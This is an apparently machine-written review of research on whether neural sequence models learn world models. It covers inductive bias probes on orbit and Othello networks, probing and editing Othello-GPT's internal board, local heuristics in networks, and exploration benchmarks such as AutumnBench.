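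But the networks then learned the rest of the rule in separate parts. When Marosi and Antal trained the smallest network on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, the probability it gave to legal replies in new positions of that kind rose from 57% to 90%. A player can't block a knight's check, so these examples included no blocks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal move fell from 39% to 35%. Training on blocks raised it to 89%. For a person, both kinds of reply follow from one rule about the king's safety.

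## What does a model show when it is asked a question it was not trained to answer?

The tests so far have a model continue a sequence, which is what it was trained to do. A person who can follow a chess game from a list of moves can also answer other questions about the position, such as who has more pawns, with almost no extra practice. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether sequence models can do something similar. They train a network to predict sequences, give it a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the true state, and study its guesses on other inputs. They call this an inductive bias probe.

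The method relies on many rules fitting the examples, so that the network's guesses show which rules it tends to use. If the network has learned a model of the world, it should tend to use rules that depend on the world's state.

### Same state, same guess

Vafa and colleagues take a world with a finite number of states and label each state 0 or 1 by coin flip. They give 100 histories the labels of the states they reach, then fine-tune a copy of the network on them, which means continuing its training on the new data. The copy then labels other histories. They do this 100 times, with new coin flips and a fresh copy each time.

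Some states may not appear among the 100 examples, and then either label would be a reasonable guess. So the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It compares the guesses with one another. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that history $x$ reaches and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the network's guess after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')],$$

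$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')].$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same prediction for histories that end in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes histories that end in different states. Two different states get the same coin-flip result half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of about one half. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that a perfect learner gets 1.

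The line of five positions is one of their test worlds, and it shows what the scores detect. "Right, right" and "right, right, stay" both end at position 3, while "right" ends at position 2. Suppose there are four invented tasks, which between them use every combination of labels for positions 2 and 3. Four kinds of learner would behave as follows:

| What the learner's guess depends on | Agreement on the two histories ending at 3 | Agreement on "right, right" and "right" | R-IB | D-IB |
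|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The last move only | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Which moves are legal next | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1 |

Random guessing earns a perfect D-IB, which becomes important later.

Numerical answers need a softer comparison. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, Vafa and colleagues measure how close the network's guesses are, averaged over all the invented tasks. With squared error, this is

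$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\right].$$

They then calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner fitted to the same examples but given the true state instead of the sequence. If the network extrapolates from the state, its values should match the oracle's, and the points should fall along the diagonal when the two are plotted against each other.

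### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also answers many other questions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

The training data described 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, as sequences of coordinates totaling 20 billion tokens. Observations were a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half. The model was a transformer with 109 million parameters. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.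 At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

The network did badly on the inductive bias probe. The invented tasks were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

Force gives a more concrete test. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

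$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the observations from our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

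| Sample | Implied law: force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't involve distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

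Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Details in their appendix make it more likely that no short formula fits the network's predictions, and that the regression picked up different chance patterns in each sample. The five "galaxies" are random samples of 1,000 points from a single test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the samples differ only by chance. If the network followed a simple wrong law, the regression should have found roughly the same formula each time. The results are therefore good evidence against a simple wrong law, but they don't show that the network switches between laws. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only take values between 0.54 and 1, although the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of up to 10,000, so the regression found almost no pattern in those samples.

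Answering the force question also requires the planet's mass, which is hard to infer from the orbits. The sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the heavier planet is also harder to move, so a pebble and Jupiter would follow almost the same path from the same starting position and velocity. The simulation left out the planets' effects on one another, so a planet's mass barely affected the training sequences. The oracle, by contrast, received the masses directly.

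Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. They included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass cancels out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal their masses. Its implied force law was $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which gets weaker with distance but is still wrong. Missing masses therefore can't explain the whole failure, but because of them the five strange formulas are weaker evidence than they seem.

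The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the paper's use of "foundation model" for networks like this one, because the term normally means a large model trained on vast amounts of data for many uses. An experiment in the paper's appendix partly answers the objection. For each of five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. The prompt described the planet and its sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the laws they implied were simpler than the orbit network's.

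Newton's law certainly appeared many times in these models' training data, so they must have failed to recognise that it applied. Five systems are a small sample, and the task may have been harder than it sounds. In the sample prompt, the planet starts 27.0 times as far from its sun as the Earth is from ours and ends 25.6 times as far, so the force increases by only about 11%. That is little evidence from which to infer an inverse-square law. All three models also date from 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

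### The line and the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues ran the 0-or-1-label version of the probe both on lines of two to five positions and on Othello. They compared the transformer, two older recurrent designs (the RNN and the LSTM), and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2) that, like the recurrent ones, carry a running summary from step to step. Every network passed the next-token test. Their top predictions were legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello.

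In Othello, two random game records almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore do well just by recognising reordered lists of moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all reorder the same ten moves.

The table shows the scores for the line of five positions and for Othello. The last column shows accuracy on a separate task, where the researchers trained each network to identify which colour has more discs. Numbers in brackets are for networks of the same design that learned the new tasks without first being trained to predict sequences.

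| Design | Line R-IB | Line D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB | Which colour has more discs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) | 79% (76%) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) | 90% (79%) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) | 96% (75%) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) | 94% (82%) |
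| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) | 97% (82%) |

On the line, learning to predict sequences raised R-IB for all five designs, so the networks learned a tendency to treat equivalent histories alike. But this tendency was far from complete, even with five states. Scores were high for the shortest lines and fell as positions were added, and the transformer consistently scored worst. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the same pattern across the experiments, with success in the simplest worlds followed by a rapid decline.

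Every design had a lower D-IB in Othello than on the line, but all except the LSTM had a higher R-IB. Vafa and colleagues write that every design did worse in Othello, which is true only of D-IB.

### Different boards, same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that these networks extrapolate from the set of legal next moves rather than from the state, since legal next moves are what the original training rewarded. They fine-tuned a network to write out the whole Othello board. When it got the board wrong, the wrong board often had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one. In their words, the network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves.

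To test this more generally, they split the pairs of different states into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones, and calculated D-IB for each group. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network that distinguishes states only by their legal moves would confuse them with one another but not with the ends.

| Design | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
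|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All ten comparisons go the predicted way. However, the networks don't entirely merge states that have the same legal moves. A learner that used only legality would score 0 on these states, and the networks' lowest score on them is 0.46.

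Similarity between positions could also produce part of the gap. On the line, two positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, and two with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that tends to give nearby positions similar labels would show the same pattern without grouping positions by their legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike than boards with different ones. Comparing equally similar pairs of boards would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

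### What the network knew, or what it learned easily?

Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a rule for making predictions. Their tests include fine-tuning, and the results directly support their conclusions about how networks adapt, but do not establish whether the original network had a correct picture of its world.

Suppose the activations of a network on the line encode both the exact position and the last move. Fine-tuning on 100 examples makes the network rely on whatever reduces the error fastest, which may be a mixture of the two. If it is, the network will give different labels to some histories that end at the same position, and its R-IB will be low even though its activations encode the position.

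The scores depend heavily on the number of fine-tuning examples. When the same pretrained Othello transformer was fine-tuned on 10 examples per task, it had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, it had an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85. With very few examples, it probably gave most histories the same label, which raises R-IB automatically. The number of fine-tuning steps mattered much less for the transformer.

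In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games had almost the same R-IB as an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71) and a much lower D-IB (0.62 against 0.84). By these scores, training on the games hadn't helped. Yet when the researchers then trained both to predict which colour had more discs, the first reached 96% accuracy and the second 75%. The first transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

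Vafa and colleagues cite this kind of transfer as support for the probe. They combine the two scores into one number, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and compare it with performance on three questions about the Othello board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better.

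But the paper reports the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from its tables, with all ten networks included, gives figures for accuracy that match the reported ones almost exactly in size, but all three are negative: −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse on the new questions. One reason is that random guessing earns a high D-IB. The untrained RNN had a D-IB of 0.99, which gives it a combined score of 22.8, while no other network is above 4.6. Without the untrained networks, the correlations among the other five are still between −0.6 and −0.7. R-IB by itself does correlate positively with accuracy across the ten networks, at 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77. This gives some support to that half of the probe, but ten networks are too few to conclude much more.

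Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, raise a different objection to the orbit experiment. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. In the vectors that the released network had learned for these tokens, the best linear reading of a coordinate had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that without a good spatial map the network can't work out distances, which it needs to work out forces.

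That explanation is plausible but incomplete because it covers only the network's input vectors. A network that predicts positions this accurately probably recovers the geometry in a later layer, or in a form that a linear probe misses.

Their other main result is more relevant to what the probe can show. They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates. When a transformer was given the last 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the dimensions less well (about 0.9). Shortening the network's memory is therefore part of their repair for the force problem, but it also made long-range predictions less accurate.

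A network can describe orbits precisely and consistently in Kepler's terms and still do badly when asked about force, so that failure would not mean it had learned only a collection of tricks. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only for a world model specified in advance. Still, nobody has shown that the original orbit network described orbits well in Kepler's terms. Liu and colleagues' orbits all had the same central mass, so force depended only on the planet's current position, whereas the original network had to infer a different mass for each star.

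### Exploring first and answering later

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to examine. An alternative is to let a system explore an unfamiliar world, then test it with a new question. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, AutumnBench, with 43 small grid worlds in which coloured objects move and interact by hidden rules. A player can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait or reset the world, with no goal, score or time limit.

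The player then faces one of three tasks. It may have to watch a sequence with part of the grid hidden and choose what the hidden part contains at the end. It may have to use a version of the world in which one rule changes, and report when the change happens. Or it may have to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. The player knows the type of task while exploring but not the details.

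Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models. The best of the five, o3, scored 27.5%, against a human baseline of 90.2%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on hidden regions, 19.8% on rule changes and 55.8% on planning. This is the most recent score available, but it is already dated. Epoch AI (*Claude Opus 4.6*) lists the model's release date as 5 February 2026 and ranks it joint 42nd of 248 models on a general index of capability.

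The human baseline is higher than a typical person's score because it takes the 80th percentile of the twenty people who attempted each problem. A yes-or-no problem therefore counts as fully solved if five of the twenty solved it. Warrier and colleagues reasonably worried that many online participants made little effort, but each model had only one attempt. The gap between the models and an average attentive person is probably smaller than the difference between 90 and 40.

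A model can also score low even if it has learned the right rules. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with a perfect world model, direct access to the program that runs each world, and it still did significantly worse than the human baseline on all three types of task. The agent used simple methods to get answers from the program. For planning, for instance, it searched only ten moves ahead. Many of the worlds are also partly random, which makes knowing the rules perfectly less useful.

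The exploration records help explain what went wrong. People often reset a world and repeated nearly the same actions with one change, as in a controlled experiment, but the AI models rarely did. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also triggered fewer of the rules, and a model cannot learn a rule it has never seen in action. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of each world's rules on average, compared with 69% to 83% for the original five models, and a model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of them.

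A model can see the relevant evidence and still answer incorrectly. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote in its notes that a blue square had moved left, from (7, 7) to (6, 7). During the test, it described the same change of coordinates as a move up. Warrier and colleagues report that the AI models tended to rely on the rules they had learned while exploring, even when they recognised that the test contradicted those rules.

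Later benchmarks differ on which of these problems is worse. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests agents on places they have explored and concludes that poor exploration limits them more than failure to retrieve what they remember. Agents normally learn to finish tasks in few steps, so they have little reason to explore. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) plants solutions in agents' paths and reports that agents consistently find this unexpected information and then ignore it. Both findings can be true, since an agent may miss most of what a world contains and also fail to use the useful things it finds.

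*Look Before You Leap* (2026) more cleanly separates exploration from the use of what was found. Different models explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and then one small model, Qwen3-4B, attempts tasks using what each explorer found. Each explorer's score is the change in Qwen3-4B's success rate compared with no exploration. Because the same model always attempts the tasks, any difference between explorers' scores must come from what they found.

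### Choosing a question that can tell models apart

This kind of test is useful only if the correct answer depends on a part of the state that the model could have learned. When a planet's mass can't be inferred from its orbit, for example, a wrong answer about the size of the force might mean only that the model had no way to learn the mass.

The answer must also differ between the world models being compared. On the line, the answer to "Is the agent at an end?" depends on the position, but a network that only groups positions by their legal moves would always answer correctly. A better question is "Is the agent's position an even number?", because the answer differs between positions 2 and 3, which have the same legal moves.

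A model may be able to answer a question it was not trained on by using an easy pattern, without knowing the state. In Othello, a transformer that had never seen a game before could learn to say whether black had more discs along the edges with 96.7% accuracy, and one that had already learned from 20 million games reached 99.6%. That question barely measures what the second model had already learned. Asking which colour has more discs is far more useful, because the gap between the models is 20 percentage points. A model can also succeed by luck. An agent that acts at random for up to 1,000 steps reaches the goal in 39.9% of AutumnBench's planning tasks on average, a higher rate than any of the original five models achieved, and in nine of the 43 worlds it succeeds every time.

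Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit predict nearly the same next position, so asking a model for that position can't easily show which description it uses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the difference would appear in situations unlike anything in the training data, though they didn't test this. One test would be to simulate a rocket that knocks a planet off its path. A network that works from the last two positions and the force between the bodies would need only two observations after the push to predict the new path correctly. A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, and its predictions would stay wrong until all hundred positions came from the new orbit.

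## What have researchers found inside models trained on board games?

Researchers can also study a trained network by examining its activations while it processes a game. They have done this most thoroughly with the Othello-GPT network trained on 20 million random games. It has eight layers and receives each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The tokens don't indicate which squares are neighbours, which player moved, or that there is a board.

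### Reading the board

*Emergent World Representations* ran partial games through the network and recorded the 512 numbers that each layer produced at the latest move. It then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from those numbers. It used 80% of the recordings to train the probes and the rest to test them.

Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. As a control, the researchers tried both kinds of probe on a network with random weights, and both got 25% to 29% of squares wrong.

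Those control scores are surprisingly good for an untrained network, but empty squares are easy to recognise because their tokens haven't appeared yet. Averaged over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 27% of the time. The control suggests that a probe can recover little more from the untrained network than which squares have discs, and that training accounts for the rest of the improvement.

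*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself instead of finding it in the network. The control only partly answers this, since a trained network could contain partial results that a probe can complete more easily. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a better answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of as black or white. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one wrong square in every four boards.

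The change of labels matters because a linear probe can only add up activations. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "theirs", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour $c$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then

$$c = m \times t.$$

A network that stores $m$ and $t$ has all the information needed to work out a disc's colour, but a linear probe for colour will do badly because no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

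### How much of the board is easy to guess?

*Emergent World Representations* used a network with random weights as its baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a more demanding one, a classifier that predicts the board without computing which discs have flipped. The version given the most information receives only simple facts about the moves, such as who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, and it gets 81% of squares right.

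Garg's linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 98.6% accurate, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This is good evidence that the network computed the flips. The linear probe for black and white was only 74.5% accurate, which is below the baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network computed the board.

The same check weakens some other well-known results. Earlier researchers trained probes that read a user's age group from a chatbot's activations with up to 98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the chatbot builds a model of its user. Garg found that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations also reached 98%. Language models playing users of a given age had generated the conversations, so age was easy to infer from the text. The chatbot may still have a model of its user, but the probe's accuracy can't establish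 that.

### Editing the board

Even a very accurate probe might find information that the network doesn't use. The researchers behind *Emergent World Representations* therefore edited the board inside the network and checked whether its moves changed to match:

1. Choose a partial game and one square, and work out which moves would be legal if the disc there had the other colour.
2. Run the network as far as its fourth layer, then adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe reads the new colour.
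3. Run the next layer, adjust its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. If $N$ moves are legal on the edited board, take the network's $N$ most likely moves. Count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

Step 3 is necessary because each layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still fit the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back.

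Judged against the new board, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The list of predicted moves is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move included means a legal one left out, and errors come in pairs. At most 6% of cases can therefore have contained any error. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edited network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. It can't have memorised the right moves for those boards from its training games.

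Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, such as the one for "this disc is mine", which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. These experiments are much stronger evidence than probe accuracy because they show that changing the model's internal representation of the board changes its moves as the rules require.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the internal board is also organised systematically. Their probe has one vector for each square and one for each of the states "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and it combines a square's vector with a state's vector to represent what is on that square. It reached 99% accuracy with 42% fewer parameters than separate linear probes. Editing several squares at once also worked, with almost no errors.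 But the researchers tried ten strengths for each edit in every test case, so this shows that a suitable edit exists, not that one fixed edit always works.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules, such as one in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's stored board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes. The networks evidently store the board the same way under both sets of rules.

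Edits to the network's internal board can show that the network uses it, but only in the kinds of case that researchers tried. The slides for Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu's *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) limit the claim to "certain layers at certain game-length". Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that the network has simpler methods for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Edits still worked after move 30, with 0.112 errors against a baseline of 1.988, so the network seems to use the board alongside these methods.

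Probe results also depend on which layer researchers test. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's error rises from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth, so a test of the last layer alone, like Balogh and Jelasity's in chess, could miss a representation of the board that the network uses in earlier layers. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the Othello approach to a chess network trained on real games, using both linear probes and changes to activations.

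### Many local rules

Researchers can find a correct board inside a network without knowing how the network computes it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong. They found many rules that each apply to a small part of the board, and their best guess is that the network has no single general procedure.

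One rule concerns A4, B4, C4 and D4, four squares in a line from the edge of the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the player who just moved. This is correct if B4 and C4 held the other player's discs and D4 held the mover's, because the move traps the two discs between A4 and D4 and flips them.

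But the rule doesn't check any of the colours. Suppose D4 is empty, and the move to A4 was legal only because it trapped discs along another line. The discs on B4 and C4 then keep their colour, but the rule still pushes the network towards reading them as "theirs". Lin and colleagues found that when the rule pushes towards the wrong colour, the network needs more layers for other rules to outweigh the mistake and identify the right one.

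They also found neurons that recognise the patterns that make a move legal. A pattern is a straight line that starts at an empty square, continues through one or more of the opponent's discs and ends at one of the player's own. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 recognised about three-quarters of the 1,036 possible patterns almost perfectly.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that reaches its prediction after at most four yes-or-no questions about the game. This worked fairly well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern. If the rules are real, this should affect the model's prediction of a move more when that pattern makes the move legal than when a different pattern does.

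Without the rules, the move's probability fell by an average of only 5.7 percentage points in the first situation and 3.1 in the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% and 1.5% of cases, respectively. The rules have some causal role, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability without them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their account misses other mechanisms.

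Most of the questions in Singh and colleagues' decision trees are about whether a square is "mine", "theirs" or empty. The local rules are therefore mostly a theory of how the network updates and uses its internal representation of the board, rather than an alternative to the idea that it has one.

The transformer's design may also make local rules hard to avoid. A person would update the board after each move, in up to 60 consecutive steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do the same. This one has eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. One reader of Lin and colleagues' report objected that even an ordinary circuit for adding numbers looks like a mass of unrelated local checks if someone examines its parts one at a time.

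That objection is correct for the second half of the task. A move is legal if and only if at least one of its patterns is on the board, so a network that detected all 1,036 patterns exactly would apply the rule perfectly, however many neurons it used. The more serious problem is rules like the one for A4, which are right only most of the time. That rule also depends on which move came last, so two games that reach the same board with different last moves can trigger different rules. If one rule misfires and nothing corrects it, the network will compute different boards for the same position, which is the kind of error the compression test detects. Such errors must be rare in the random-game network, since its compression score was 0.98.

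### Arithmetic without a general method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. Given "226 − 68 =", the model seems to combine the effects of many neurons, each responding to some feature of the problem, rather than subtract column by column. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the score of 158 or of a group of answers that includes it, and together they usually make 158 the most likely answer.

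Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into recognisable types of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers from about 95% to 66% on average, with less effect on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more rule neurons associated with them than the ones it got right, so a shortage of relevant rules didn't seem to cause the errors. But the combined support of those neurons for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

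The comparison with Othello is limited because a finite list of patterns can cover every Othello board, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, but no fixed list of number ranges covers all of arithmetic. The models they studied also read numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. Models that read digits separately may use a different method.

### Do other networks learn the same board?

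Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Instead of training probes, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that turned one model's activations into another's on the same games. The matched activations had cosine similarities between 69% and 97%, where 100% means they point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that the models learned to represent the board than the earlier probes provided.

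This comparison is weaker evidence in one important respect, because it compares the models only with each other, not with the true board. Two models could match because both learned the same shortcuts, or because both store the list of moves in a similar way. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games each. After that many random games, their top moves were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. Models can evidently be very similar without a correct grasp of the game, since Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2%, although each chose an illegal move about a third of the time.

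The paper's good results on legal moves were also weaker when the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If each move had failed independently 0.1% of the time, only about 0.2% of pairs would have contained an error. Yuan and Søgaard report the gap but don't find its cause.

### Where the internal board fails

Lin and colleagues guessed that Othello-GPT's remaining errors come from rare situations that its local rules handle badly, but they didn't test this. Garg's results are consistent with that guess. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the move list doesn't record passes. The network's top move was legal in 99.94% of all positions but only 98.67% of positions after a pass, so errors were more than 20 times as common there.

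One possible cause is that the network relies on players taking turns. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, used only every other move. This separates the two players' moves until someone passes, then mixes them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the network must have some way of detecting passes, because it still gets most of these positions right.

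Performance also gets worse late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. At that point, about one in 14 moves sampled from the network's probabilities would be illegal, but a test that checks only the top move misses most of this. Probe accuracy also falls in the endgame. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not need the whole board by then, or that it may have learned other methods because the board is hard for it to compute.

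The network trained on championship games is a much clearer case of a board that is partly readable but unreliable. The best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board, compared with about one per board for the random-game network. That is far from near-perfect, yet Cao and colleagues cite this network's failures as evidence that a model can have a near-perfect readable board and still depend on memorised patterns. The error is well below the 25% for a network with random weights, but a single wrong disc can make an illegal move look legal. The championship network also failed almost every compression test and rarely recovered from an unexpected move.

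These figures don't show whether the championship network computes the wrong board or computes the right one but uses it badly. The probe could also be misreading a board that the network has right. Researchers could find out by repeating Balogh and Jelasity's chess check on this network, to see whether its illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe reads.

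## Was the Manhattan model's map missing, or present and misused?

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues reported that the Manhattan network trained on random walks contains an accurate street map and uses it to choose its turns. They trace its illegal turns to moments when it fails to track its position on that map. This is strong evidence that the network learned the streets. The evidence doesn't apply to the two networks trained on efficient routes, which handled detours far worse and whose internal maps still look poor.

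### Reading the map

The network has 48 layers, and each produces 1,600 numbers, called activations, at every step of a ride. Beckmann and colleagues averaged these activations over many visits to the same intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in a space of 1,600 dimensions. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current activations.

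At layer 18, the reading was right 99.7% of the time. That average could hide a few badly represented neighbourhoods, so each intersection was also scored separately. The reading was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides, and 78% accurate for the worst one. A linear formula could also recover the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been fitted to, with an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for a network with random weights.

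A map must also include the streets, and the network's average activations at each intersection encoded which turns are legal there. When the researchers fed those activations directly into the network's output step, the turns with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones at 99.4% of intersections. Always guessing the most common set of legal turns would be right at only 9.6%.

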